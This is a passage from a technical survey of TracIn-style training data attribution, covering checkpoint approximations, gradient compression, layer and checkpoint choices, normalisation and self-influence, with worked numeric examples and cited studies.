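Garima and colleagues present this division as the natural way to read the formula. Wang and colleagues later gave a stronger justification using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. A player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds to every group of the others. It is the only rule that satisfies four fairness conditions, including that equal contributors get equal shares and that the shares add up to the total.

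Here the players are the examples in a batch, and a group's payoff is the fall in test loss when only that group contributes to the step. A lowers the loss by 0.195 alone and by 0.2 when it joins B, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.1975. B's is −0.09875. Under the first-order approximation, an example adds the same amount to every group, so its average is its own term in the TracIn sum. This justification applies to each step from the weights the run reached, but doesn't show how a network trained on only part of the data would perform.

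### From every step to a few checkpoints

TracIn still needs the weights from every step and a record of every batch. TracInCP, the version that most people use, replaces these with $k$ saved checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla_w \ell(w_{t_i}, z) \cdot \nabla_w \ell(w_{t_i}, z')$$

The checkpoint version of TracIn computes a term for every training example at each checkpoint, whether or not a recent batch contained that example. The derivation assumes that, between consecutive checkpoints, training visits each example exactly once and the learning rate stays constant. It also replaces the gradients at each visit with those at the next checkpoint.

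If the final weight of 0.08 is the only checkpoint in the two-step run, A scores 0.369 and B scores −0.207:

| Method | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact change in test loss | 0.38 | −0.2232 | 0.1568 |
| First-order TracIn | 0.40 | −0.216 | 0.184 |
| TracInCP, final checkpoint | 0.369 | −0.207 | 0.161 |

The TracInCP sum is closer to the actual fall than the first-order sum, but this is a coincidence. The weight barely moved in this run, whereas in real training the gradients can change greatly between checkpoints.

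The published TracInCP formula also omits the factor $1/b$ from the minibatch version. This doesn't affect the ranking if the batch size is constant, but the scores no longer add up to the fall in test loss. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Garima and colleagues used batches of 1,000 and a checkpoint every 30 passes through the data. The missing factor makes the scores 1,000 times too large, and counting one visit between checkpoints instead of 30 makes them 30 times too small, so they would add up to about 33 times the actual fall even if the gradients hardly changed between checkpoints. Garima and colleagues say the one-visit assumption matters only for an approximate version of the lemma and that TracInCP is useful without it. But they also advise users to inspect enough influential examples to account for the loss on the test example, which requires rescaling the scores first.

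They also consider TracInCP better than the ideal version in one respect, because it ignores the order in which a particular run visited the examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that two identical training examples rarely appear in the same batches, so their TracIn scores can differ by several orders of magnitude, whereas TracInCP always gives them the same score. Wang and colleagues warn that TracInCP can deviate significantly from the step-by-step version and depends heavily on the chosen checkpoints. Both points are valid. TracInCP ignores the order of the examples, but its checkpoints still come from a single run.

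Because the method uses every example at every checkpoint, it can also score an example from outside the training set. The score then estimates how the test loss would have changed if training had visited that example at each checkpoint. This is useful for testing a candidate example before adding it, although the example had no effect on the existing checkpoints.

Garima and colleagues tested the choice of checkpoints on MNIST by correlating TracInCP scores with first-order TracIn scores for 100 test images. A single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with TracIn than the last checkpoint did. Adding checkpoints improved the agreement, especially if they came from periods when the loss was falling quickly. By the end of training, most losses are nearly flat and their gradients are tiny, so late checkpoints add little. Garima and colleagues also recommend avoiding checkpoints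 from the very beginning, when the loss fluctuates. This test measures how well TracInCP reproduces TracIn, but not whether either predicts the effect of removing data.

### Proponents and opponents

Garima and colleagues call a training example with a positive score a proponent of the test example, and one with a negative score an opponent. Koh and Liang had called such examples "helpful" and "harmful". The neutral terms are useful when the test label is wrong. If someone labels a test photo of a cat as "dog", its proponents are the training examples that pushed the network towards the wrong answer.

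To show what the lists look like, Garima and colleagues computed TracInCP for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using three checkpoints and only the last layer. They left out training images that the network misclassified. The proponents were mostly images with the same label as the test image. Opponents often showed something similar from another class:

- For a church, the opponents included castles.
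- For a Boston bull terrier, they included French bulldogs.
- For a wheel, they included magnifying loupes and spotlights.
- For a chameleon, they included another lizard, an agama, but also broccoli and jackfruit.

The network had misclassified one test image of a microphone as a band-aid. The microphones among the image's top proponents had a different style. Garima and colleagues suggest that adding more microphones like the one in the test image might correct the error, but they didn't test this.

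They also trained a text classifier on DBPedia, a set of Wikipedia titles and abstracts in 14 classes. One test article, in the class "OfficeHolder", describes Manuel Azaña, a prime minister and president of Spain. Its strongest proponents were articles about office holders in Switzerland, Colombia and Hong Kong. Its three strongest opponents were all in the class "Artist": a Polish Renaissance poet who was also a politician, an American pop singer who was also a politician, and an Irish musician whose father was a politician. Training on these articles leads the classifier to associate political words with artists, which raises the loss on an article about a politician. To improve the classifier, one could look for more articles about people with both careers.

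These cases are easy to understand, but Garima and colleagues present them as illustrations and not as an evaluation. Part of the pattern also follows directly from the formula, as it did when Koh and Liang left out the Hessian. In the last layer, the dot product of two gradients is the product of two simpler ones:

$$\big[(p - y)\cdot(p' - y')\big]\,\big[h \cdot h'\big]$$

Here $p - y$ and $p' - y'$ are the prediction errors on the two examples, and $h$ and $h'$ are the features that enter the last layer. If the labels match, the two errors have the same sign for every class, and the features of a ResNet-50 are never negative. An image with the test image's label therefore cannot be an opponent, apart from small errors that come from compressing the gradients. Since opponents would have other labels whatever the data, the informative part is which images of other classes rank highest.

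A proponent can still come from a different class than the test image. If the network wrongly assigns a high probability to the same third class for both the training image and the test image, a step that corrects this error on one also tends to correct it on the other. Mucsányi and colleagues give an example where training on a photo labeled "sunglasses", taken inside a car, lowers the loss on a photo of a zucchini.

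### Why duplicates separate TracIn from deletion

The leave-one-out effect compares the final test loss after training with and without an example. TracIn keeps the training set fixed and follows the test loss during training, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call an "orthogonal perspective" on influence. In the two-step run, the two measures happen to be close. Removing A and training only on B gives a test loss of 2.205, so the leave-one-out effect of A is 0.3618, compared with its exact influence of 0.38. For B the two values are identical, because B came last and removing it changes no later step.

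Ideal influence and leave-one-out effect can be completely different when the training data contains duplicates. Suppose the model trains alternately on A and an exact copy of A until the weight reaches 2 and the test loss is zero. The ideal influences are about 1.10 for the copy used first and 0.90 for the other, which add up to the total fall of 2 in the test loss. But if either copy is removed, the other still brings the loss to zero, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero.

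This is why Garima and colleagues object to measuring influence by deletion, and the objection also applies to near-copies. Deleting whole groups would solve the problem, but only if the groups were already known.

Wang and colleagues propose a partial compromise, a second-order score with a term for the interaction between examples in the same batch. This term lowers an example's score if the batch contains similar ones. In the one-weight model, a batch of A and its copy gives each a score of 0.19, compared with 0.195 if only one of them contributes. The reduction is small because one copy's contribution to a single step leaves plenty of loss for the other to reduce. The copies become redundant over the whole run, and a score computed one step at a time mostly fails to capture this.

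Researchers have made other arguments for tracing a training run. Mucsányi and colleagues question whether anyone cares about the effect of an infinitesimal change in one example's weight, which is what influence functions calculate. They also argue that predicting the effect of removing examples and retraining is often not the real goal. If a self-driving car has killed a pedestrian, investigators want to find the training data responsible for the wrong predictions, and may not care how well a method approximates retraining. Wang and colleagues add that people usually want to know about the network they deployed, not an average over many networks. Tracing gives a definite answer for that network and can show when in training an example had the most effect.

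The objection to infinitesimal changes is weaker than it sounds, because influence functions use them to estimate the effect of deleting an example entirely, and people often have to decide whether to delete one. The investigators of the car accident might also want to know whether the car would have stopped if a certain image had not been in the training set, and TracIn doesn't measure that. Wang and colleagues accept that retraining is the better choice for someone who wants to understand the learning process in general, such as a company deciding which data to buy for its next model.

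TracIn scores can also keep growing after the model has stopped improving. Suppose the one-weight model keeps alternating between A and B at the same learning rate. After about 20 passes, the weight moves back and forth between 0.42 and 0.58. Each step on A then lowers the test loss by 0.237, and each step on B raises it by the same amount. The lemma still holds because these changes cancel, but with each pass A's score rises by 0.237 and B's falls by as much. After a thousand passes, A's score is over 200, although the test loss started at only 2. Most of that score comes from reversing the effect of B's steps. The leave-one-out effects, by contrast, settle at 3.25 for A and −1.25 for B.

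This growth makes the size of a TracIn score hard to interpret by itself, although learning rates usually decrease during training, which slows the growth, and a ranking may hardly change if all scores grow together. Mucsányi and colleagues find TracIn more intuitive than influence functions, but conclude that only experiments can show which one suits a given purpose.

### Path kernels

The sum of dot products in TracIn also appears in a theory of what neural networks learn. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. A kernel machine stores training examples $x_i$ and makes a prediction for a new input $x$ by comparing it with each of them:

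$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\, K(x, x_i) + b$$

The coefficients $a_i$ and $b$ are fixed once training ends. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, showed that one can write the output of a trained network in a similar form, using what he calls the path kernel:

$$K(x, x') = \int \nabla_w f(x) \cdot \nabla_w f(x')\, dt$$

The integral runs along the path the weights take during training. Two inputs are similar if the same changes in the weights moved the network's outputs for both in the same direction.

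TracIn uses gradients of the loss rather than gradients of the output. For a network with a single output, the loss gradient is the output gradient times the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. For squared loss, this derivative is the prediction error, so each TracIn term is a path-kernel term multiplied by the errors on both examples. Once the network fits a training example perfectly, that example adds nothing further to the TracIn score, even if it is very similar to the test example.

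Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, use a version with loss gradients, called the loss path kernel $K_T$. If training uses all $n$ examples at every moment and takes infinitely small steps, then

$$\ell(w_T, z') = \ell(w_0, z') - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_T(z', z_i)$$

This is the summation lemma in continuous time, and $K_T(z', z_i)/n$ is the influence of $z_i$. The first-order approximation is exact here because the loss's curvature adds no error when the steps are infinitesimal.

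Domingos argued from his theorem that deep networks in effect memorise their training data and compare new inputs with it, and he questioned the common view that they discover new representations. But as he acknowledges in a remark after the proof, the coefficients $a_i$ and $b$ in his formula depend on the new input $x$. Each $a_i$ is an average over training, weighted by the similarity between $x$ and $x_i$ at each moment, and $b$ is the untrained network's output for $x$. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) points out that such a model can be much more complex than a typical kernel machine. Letting the coefficients vary with the input removes much of what makes kernel machines simple to analyse. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, show that the kernel-machine description is exact for the rate at which the network's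 output changes at a given moment, which corresponds to a single term of TracIn and not to the sum.

The theorem also assumes infinitely small steps. Courtois and colleagues extend it to ordinary gradient descent, with an error that grows with the sum of the squared learning rates. Halving the learning rate and taking twice as many steps halves this sum. Domingos considers the assumption reasonable at learning rates such as 0.001, but the learning rate in Garima and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run reached 0.1.

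Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, found that training with practical step sizes doesn't follow the idealised path closely. They remove the error by averaging the test gradient along the straight line between the old and new weights at each step. The training gradient stays fixed during the step because the optimiser computes it only once. The same correction makes TracIn exact in the two-step run. During the step on A, the test gradient goes from −2 to −1.8, with an average of −1.9, so the result is 0.1 × (−2) × (−1.9) = 0.38. For B, the average is −1.86 and the result is −0.2232.

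In general, this gives a separate kernel machine for each training step. Bell and colleagues combine them into a single kernel machine for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, because the derivative of that loss with respect to the log probabilities is constant. They also set the last layer's weights to zero before training, so that the network starts with the same output for every input and $b$ no longer depends on $x$.

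Even an exact path kernel doesn't show what would happen without a particular example. The kernel depends on the training path, which depends on the whole training set, so removing one example deletes its term from the sum but also changes the similarities between the remaining examples and the test example. Chen and colleagues derive a limit on how far the final weights can move when one training example changes. The limit is inversely proportional to the number of training examples, but for the non-convex losses of neural networks it grows exponentially with training time. With a limit this loose, the theory alone can't guarantee that TracIn scores approximate the effect of deletion, though real networks may be far more stable than this worst case.

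## Choices that make TracIn affordable and change its answers

TracInCP compares a test example's gradient with the gradient of every training example at every checkpoint. With one million training examples, one billion weights and five checkpoints, the training gradients contain 5 × 10¹⁵ numbers, which would fill 20 petabytes at four bytes each. Recomputing the gradients instead of storing them would take five million forward and backward passes for every new batch of test examples. Compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers reduces the total to 82 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. The five million passes are still necessary, but only once, because the compressed gradients can be stored and reused.

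Many people also reduce TracIn's computation by using fewer checkpoints or only some of the layers. Compression is meant to preserve the scores, but leaving out checkpoints or layers can change which examples rank highest.

### Random projection

Garima and colleagues compress gradients by multiplying them by a random matrix $G$ with $d$ rows and one column per weight. Its entries are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. For any two gradients $u$ and $v$,

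$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Gu)\cdot(Gv)\big] = u^\top\,\mathbb{E}[G^\top G]\,v = u\cdot v$$

This works because $G^\top G$ is the identity matrix on average. Each diagonal entry is a sum of $d$ squares that each have mean $1/d$, and each off-diagonal entry is a sum of products that average to zero.

Random signs have the same property and are easier to check by hand. Take the gradients $u$ = (2, 1) and $v$ = (1, 3), whose dot product is 5. If $G$ is the single row (1, 1), the gradients become 3 and 4, with a product of 12. If it is (1, −1), they become 1 and −2, with a product of −2. The other two choices of signs give the same two products, so the average is 5, although each individual product is off by 7. Adding rows to $G$ reduces this error by averaging over more random signs.

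If the projection matrix has $d$ rows and normally distributed entries, the typical error in the dot product of two nearly perpendicular gradients is the product of their lengths divided by $\sqrt{d}$. For 4,096 rows, this is about 0.016 times the product of the lengths. A pair with a cosine of 0.2 therefore roughly keeps its place in the ranking, but a cosine of 0.005 is too small to distinguish from the error. The strongest proponents and opponents can usually still be identified, while the order of the many examples in the middle becomes largely random.

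For a model with a billion weights, the matrix with 4,096 rows has about four trillion entries, and multiplying every gradient by it would take far longer than computing the gradients.

### The rank-one form of a linear layer's gradient

Most of the weights in a typical network belong to linear layers, which multiply an input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get $y = Wx$. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$, the chain rule gives

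$$\nabla_W \ell = \delta\, x^\top$$

Every row of this matrix is a multiple of $x$, so it has rank one. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a gradient with 16.8 million entries, but 8,192 numbers determine all of them. The dot product of two such gradients is

$$(\delta x^\top)\cdot(\delta' x'^\top) = (\delta\cdot\delta')\,(x\cdot x')$$

The earlier formula for the last layer, with prediction errors and features, is a special case.

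Garima and colleagues also use this structure to make projection faster. They project $\delta$ and $x$ separately with two independent random matrices, for example to 64 numbers each, and multiply the results to get a 64 × 64 table of 4,096 numbers. Dot products between these tables are still correct on average. For the layer described above, the two matrices together have about half a million entries, compared with 69 billion for a single matrix applied to the whole gradient.

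The two-sided version is noisier for the same number of stored values. Suppose two examples have similar inputs, with a cosine of 0.9, but perpendicular output gradients, so the true dot product of their gradients is zero. Relative to the product of the gradient lengths, the typical error is 0.016 with a single matrix of 4,096 rows and about 0.11 with two matrices of 64 rows each. Similar inputs are common in layers whose inputs are never negative, so the extra noise can matter.

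In a language model, a linear layer processes each token separately, so its gradient is a sum of rank-one matrices, one per token. For a text of $T$ tokens, storing all the pairs of $\delta$ and $x$ takes $T(N_i + N_o)$ numbers, where $N_i$ and $N_o$ are the layer's input and output sizes, while storing the full gradient takes $N_i N_o$. If both sizes are 4,096, the pairs take less space only for texts shorter than 2,048 tokens.

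### Nearest-neighbour search and low-rank storage

After compression, an engineer can multiply each training example's gradient at each checkpoint by the learning rate and join the results into one long vector. The test example's gradients are joined in the same order, without the learning rates. The TracInCP score is then the dot product of the two vectors. Garima and colleagues suggest loading the training vectors into an approximate nearest-neighbour library, which finds the largest dot products without calculating all of them. Searching with the negative of the test vector finds the opponents. The library has to search by dot product, not distance, because the two give the same order only if all the training vectors have the same length.

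Even compressed gradients take time to read from disk. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) found that an existing method took 211 seconds to score a batch of queries for GPT-2 small and about 233,000 passages from Wikipedia. Loading the stored gradients took 96 per cent of that time. LoRIF reduces the loading by storing two thin matrices for each layer, with $c$ columns each, whose product approximates the $d_2 \times d_1$ table of projected gradients. It therefore stores $c(d_1 + d_2)$ numbers per layer instead of $d_1 d_2$. With $c = 1$, this cut the query time to 11 seconds.

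The table shows how much this would save in the billion-weight example if the weights were split across 100 linear layers, each with its own 64 × 64 projection.

| Stored for each example and checkpoint | Numbers | Total for a million examples and five checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 1,000,000,000 | 20 petabytes |
| Projection of each layer to 64 × 64 | 409,600 | 8.2 terabytes |
| Rank-one version of each projection | 12,800 | 256 gigabytes |
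| One projection of the whole gradient | 4,096 | 82 gigabytes |

A rank-one approximation discards part of every gradient that comes from more than one token, and unlike the error from random projection, this error does not average out to zero. Li and colleagues still found that, for a given amount of storage, using a larger projection at rank one worked better than raising the rank. At rank one, quadrupling the size of the projected table only doubles the storage, and it improved the scores more than quadrupling the rank, which quadruples the storage.

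On OLMo-3-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, LoRIF shrank the stored gradients from 1,639 to 81 gibibytes and cut the time for 1,000 queries from 782 to 36 seconds. The results were slightly worse. When Li and colleagues trained the model for one more step on the highest-ranked examples, the probability of the query text rose by 0.50 percentage points, compared with 0.55 for the older method. With a larger projection and 647 gibibytes of storage, the increase was 0.99 points. LoRIF also corrects for the curvature of the loss, which makes it an influence function, but the same storage method works for the plain dot products in TracIn.

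Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, dropped the curvature correction and used gradients from only the last four blocks of the language model. They processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors. In their tests, the size of the projection had little effect on quality. The LoRIF result was different, probably because the task was different. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradient similarity could identify the maths questions a model had newly learned to answer. This may need less precision than predicting how a model's outputs change when part of the training data is missing.

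### What dattri-LLM measured

Software also affects how much time and memory TracIn takes. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that calculates TracIn and related scores for large language models. For each layer and operation, the library uses either full gradient matrices or the pairs of $\delta$ and $x$, whichever it estimates will take fewer calculations. Both options give the same scores, apart from rounding. In a test with 32-token texts, always using full matrices took 4.8 times as much memory as letting the library choose. With 2,048-token texts, always using the pairs took about 17 per cent longer.

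Liu and colleagues compared their library with three others on Qwen language models, using four H200 graphics processors and 512-token texts. Averaged over several methods and model sizes, their library was 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competitor. For plain gradient dot products at one checkpoint, it processed 613 texts per second with a model of half a billion weights, compared with 177 for the best competitor. With a model of 110 billion weights, it processed 6.9 per second, compared with 4.9. At these speeds, their library would take about 27 minutes per checkpoint to process a million texts with the small model and 40 hours with the large one. Five checkpoints of the large model would take more than eight days.

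dattri-LLM's speed advantage depends on the setup. When Liu and colleagues ran all the libraries with the same batch size on a model with 410 million weights and a single A40 GPU, projected dot products took 41 seconds with dattri-LLM and 39 with Bergson. In that test, dattri-LLM's larger gains were on methods that also estimate curvature.

They also measured how much compression reduces accuracy. They replayed GPT-2's training, leaving out one text at a time, and compared the changes in loss with a score designed for AdamW, the optimiser they used. With full gradients, the average Spearman correlation was 0.845 and scoring took 1,137 seconds. Ten random samples of 8,192 gradient entries per layer gave 0.762 in 28 seconds, and ten samples of 512 entries gave 0.680 in 10 seconds. The fastest version may be good enough for someone who only needs a list of texts to read.

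They sampled entries of the gradient instead of projecting it because Adam-type optimisers rescale each entry separately. A random projection mixes the entries, which makes it impossible to apply the rescaling afterwards.

### Which checkpoints to use

Garima and colleagues recommend using checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling, and warn that the final model alone may give noisy scores. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) says that people often use only the last checkpoint because each additional one adds considerable work. This version is known as GradDot, but some papers still call it TracIn. For example, *Gradient-Based Data Valuation Improves Curriculum Learning for Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (Li, Li and Chen, 2026) gives the formula with a sum over checkpoints, but uses only the final one and sets its learning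 rate to 1. Scoring 5,148 driving scenarios this way took 46 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

Using only the last checkpoint favours examples that the network still gets wrong. Suppose a typical example has a gradient of 4 early in training and 0.1 at the end, after the network has learned it, while a mislabelled one has a gradient of 1 at both points. The test example's gradient is 1 early on and 0.5 at the end. With equal learning rates, the typical example scores 4 + 0.05 = 4.05 over both checkpoints and the mislabelled one scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. At the last checkpoint alone, they score 0.05 and 0.5, so the mislabelled example ranks higher even though the typical one did more to lower the test loss over training.

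Different checkpoints from the middle of training can also give different rankings. Garima and colleagues mislabelled some CIFAR-10 images and ranked the images by each one's influence on its own loss. The top tenth of the ranking included more of the mislabelled deer and frogs when they used the checkpoint from epoch 30, and more of the mislabelled trucks when they used the one from epoch 150. The researchers suggest that the network learns different classes at different times.

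The formula weights each checkpoint by its learning rate. In that CIFAR-10 run the rate fell from 0.1 to 0.0001, so the first three of the nine checkpoints had about 90 per cent of the total weight. Garima and colleagues found that weighting all the checkpoints equally gave similar results, and they suggest that users can leave the learning rate out. But they tested this only on finding wrong labels, and the lists of proponents for individual test images might change more.

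### Which layers to use

Garima and colleagues used only the last layer for their ImageNet and DBPedia examples, as many others do with large models. Yeh, Taly and colleagues argue in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) that this is a poor choice for text classifiers. Nearly every example uses the last layer's weights and so has a large gradient there. These gradients point in different directions and mostly cancel during training. The weights hardly change, but each example still receives a large positive or negative score based on its own gradient.

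They measure this cancellation for a group of weights by adding up the lengths of all the training examples' gradients, multiplied by the learning rate, and dividing by the distance the weights moved between checkpoints. A high ratio means that most of the examples' effects on the weights cancelled out. In a small convolutional network trained on news articles, the ratio was 16,789 for the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, and 2,555 for the other weights. Biases made up only 102 of the network's 21,222 parameters outside the word embeddings, but their gradients contributed slightly more to the total length than those of all the others combined.

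Yeh and colleagues then tested each layer's scores. For each test article, they removed the strongest proponents or opponents, retrained the network and measured the change in the probability of the correct class. Removing proponents should lower this probability, and removing opponents should raise it. The table shows the average change for several numbers of removed articles, using scores that leave out biases.

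| Layer used for TracIn | Average cosine between gradients | Change after removing proponents | Change after removing opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.035 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second layer | 0.075 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third layer | 0.21 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last layer | 0.23 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All layers | | −0.065 | +0.046 |

When TracIn scores were computed from the last layer, removing supposed opponents made the predictions worse. Scores computed from the word embeddings did about as well as those from all the layers together. In later layers, the gradients of different articles are more alike, which makes it harder to tell which articles matter for a particular prediction.

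An embedding has a nonzero gradient only if its word appears in the text. The score therefore reduces to a sum over the words that the training text $z$ and the test text $z'$ share:

$$\sum_{v\, \in\, z \cap z'} \nabla_{e_v}\ell(w, z)\cdot\nabla_{e_v}\ell(w, z')$$

where $e_v$ is the embedding of word $v$. The full score adds this up over checkpoints, as usual. It also shows which shared words contributed most. The method sounds as though it could only find texts with the same vocabulary, but the gradients reach the embeddings through all the later layers, so they depend on the context of each word. Language models also add start and end markers to every text, so even two texts with no words in common share some tokens. On three classification tasks with fine-tuned transformers, Yeh and colleagues report that the method did 4 to 10 times better than existing ones in deletion tests.

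They limit the claim to networks in which every layer was trained to produce a single classification. Their result may not apply to models that generate text, for which Reddy and colleagues used the last four blocks. Reddy and colleagues found that two blocks gave noticeably worse results than four, and that six or eight added little. Using the last four blocks is also much faster than using the embeddings, because the backward pass can stop after four blocks instead of going through the whole network.

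Instead of choosing layers by hand, it is possible to learn how much each should count. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, multiply each layer's dot product by a weight $a_j$:

$$\sum_j a_j\; g_j(z)\cdot g_j(z')$$

Here $g_j$ is the part of the gradient that belongs to layer $j$. The true influences are unknown, so the procedure starts from an existing method's ranking and treats its top examples as correct. It then adjusts the weights to make the average score of the top examples as large as possible relative to the overall size of the scores, updating the list as it goes. This takes less than a minute once the dot products for each layer are available. The learned weights improved a single-checkpoint version of TracIn on image classifiers and GPT-2, including in tests against retraining. But the weights depend on the initial list,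 so if outliers fill it, the procedure may favour the layers that rank them highest.

The weights can also change what kind of influence the score measures. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator on pictures with known subjects, styles or backgrounds, then traced newly generated pictures back to the training set. Without learned weights, 19 per cent of the ten highest-ranked training images matched the new picture's subject and 62 per cent matched its style. With weights learned for subjects, 51 per cent matched the subject and 31 per cent matched the style. Finding which artist's work influenced a picture may therefore require different layers from finding where its subject came from.

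That experiment used D-TRAK, a related method that takes gradients of a function other than the training loss. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, found that scores based on several such functions agreed better with retraining than scores based on the loss. One of these functions is the squared length of the generator's output, which doesn't measure error. They have no satisfactory explanation for this result.

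### Large gradients and how to normalise them

Another problem comes from the dot product itself, which equals

$$g\cdot g' = \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g'\rVert\,\cos(g, g')$$

For a given test example, $\lVert g'\rVert$ is the same for every training example at a checkpoint, so the ranking depends on the length of the training gradient and the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If one training gradient is a hundred times as long as the others, its example will be a strong proponent or opponent of almost every test example whose gradient isn't nearly perpendicular to it. Outliers often have such long gradients, as do the misclassified examples that Garima and colleagues left out of their lists. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the opposite problem, a "low-loss penalty" in which examples that the network predicts confidently have short gradients and consistently appear to have no influence.

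In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured the effect with influence functions, which have the same weakness. They listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Only 4,869 different images filled the 50,000 places on these lists, and the network gave their labels an average probability of just 0.51.

The simplest remedy is to divide by both lengths and rank by cosine similarity:

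$$\cos(g, g') = \frac{g\cdot g'}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g'\rVert}$$

Suppose the test gradient is (1, 0), an outlier's gradient is (6, 8), and a typical training example's gradient is (0.4, 0.3). The dot product with the test gradient is 6 for the outlier and 0.4 for the typical example, so the outlier ranks first. Dividing these by the training gradients' lengths, 10 and 0.5, gives cosines of 0.6 and 0.8, so the typical example ranks first instead. LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data for language models, also uses cosine similarity.

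Barshan and colleagues derive their own remedy, relative influence, by asking which training example would change the test loss most if reweighting it could change the model only by a fixed amount. If the limit applies to the distance the weights move, the answer is the influence divided by that distance:

$$\frac{\mathrm{IF}(z, z')}{\lVert H^{-1} g\rVert}$$

If it applies to the expected squared change in the loss across the model's predictions, the answer is

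$$\frac{\mathrm{IF}(z, z')}{\sqrt{\mathrm{IF}(z, z)}}$$

Without the Hessian, both formulas rank examples in the same order as cosine similarity does. On CIFAR-10, relative influence increased the number of different images in the lists from 4,869 to 26,430 and raised the average probability of their labels from 0.51 to 0.93.

Hammoudeh and Lowd proposed renormalised influence in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022). It replaces every gradient in a score with a vector of length 1 in the same direction. Applied to TracInCP, it gives

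$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\; \frac{\nabla_w\ell(w_{t_i}, z)}{\lVert\nabla_w\ell(w_{t_i}, z)\rVert}\cdot\frac{\nabla_w\ell(w_{t_i}, z')}{\lVert\nabla_w\ell(w_{t_i}, z')\rVert}$$

which is a sum of cosines weighted by the learning rate. Dividing by the length of the test gradient can't change the ranking at a single checkpoint, but it matters when there are several. Without it, checkpoints where the test example has a high loss dominate the sum. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried dividing only by the part of the length that comes from the derivative of the loss. This worked best in some of their experiments, while the full version worked best at finding planted harmful examples in text.

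Isonuma and Titov give a small example in which normalisation changed the ranking of training data. They fine-tuned a language model on a mixture of four sets of questions and estimated how much each set affected its performance on a test task. Retraining showed that the most useful set had the same task and answer format as the test. Cosine similarity also ranked this set first, but TracIn and GradDot gave the top rank to the set with the same task and a different format. The result was the same for a second mixture. Each mixture had only four sets, so this is limited evidence that cosine similarity is generally better.

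Normalising discards the size of each example's effect. In the two-vector example, a training step on the outlier lowers the test loss 15 times as much as a step on the typical example, but the cosines don't show this difference. Normalised scores also no longer add up to the fall in test loss. And a well-learned example can rank first because its tiny gradient aligns closely with the test example's gradient, even though it barely moved the weights at that checkpoint.

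Barshan and colleagues measured the effect with logistic regression on MNIST. They removed the top-ranked training image for each of 100 test images and retrained. Removing the image chosen by ordinary influence changed the weights and the training losses about ten times as much as removing the one chosen by relative influence. They suggest that developers may need high-loss examples for debugging, but that typical examples give users better explanations. Cosine similarity also cannot rank examples by self-influence, because the cosine between any gradient and itself is 1.

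## Self-influence and the search for mislabelled examples

An example's self-influence is its influence on its own loss. To compute it with TracInCP, one uses the same example as both the training and the test example, so each dot product becomes a squared gradient length:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z, z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \lVert \nabla_w \ell(w_{t_i}, z) \rVert^2$$

Self-influence describes a single example and is never negative, so it works as a difficulty score. Engineers mainly use it to look for wrong labels, sorting the training set by self-influence and inspecting the highest-scoring examples first. It also takes much less computation than influence between examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, it needs 50,000 gradient lengths per checkpoint, while comparing all pairs would take more than a billion dot products.

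### How self-influence differs from GraNd

GraNd also measures gradient length, but it averages over training runs instead of adding up checkpoints.

| | Self-influence in TracInCP | GraNd |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | Squared | Not squared |
| Training runs | One | Average of several, usually ten |
| Points in training | Several checkpoints | One |
| Weighting | Learning rate at each checkpoint | None |

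With one run and one checkpoint, self-influence and GraNd rank examples identically, because squaring doesn't change the order of non-negative numbers. With several checkpoints, squaring gives more weight to brief peaks. Suppose the learning rate is constant and one image has gradient lengths of 3 and 0 at two checkpoints, while another has 2 and 2. The sums of squares are 9 and 8, so the first image ranks higher, although its average gradient length is lower. Self-influence covers more of training than GraNd, but it also includes the peculiarities of a single run.

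Many experiments use only the last layer. Leaving out biases, the score then depends only on the prediction error and the features $h$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \lVert p_i - y \rVert^2\, \lVert h_i \rVert^2$$

The error term is the square of the quantity that EL2N averages. Last-layer self-influence therefore measures how wrong the network was at each checkpoint, multiplied by the squared length of the image's feature vector. If two images have the same errors but one has a feature vector twice as long, that image scores four times as high.

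Influence functions also give a self-influence score, $\frac{1}{n}\, g^\top H^{-1} g$, where $g$ is the example's gradient at the end of training. The inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions where the average loss is nearly flat, so this score depends on the gradient's direction as well as its length.

### Why wrong labels and rare examples both score high

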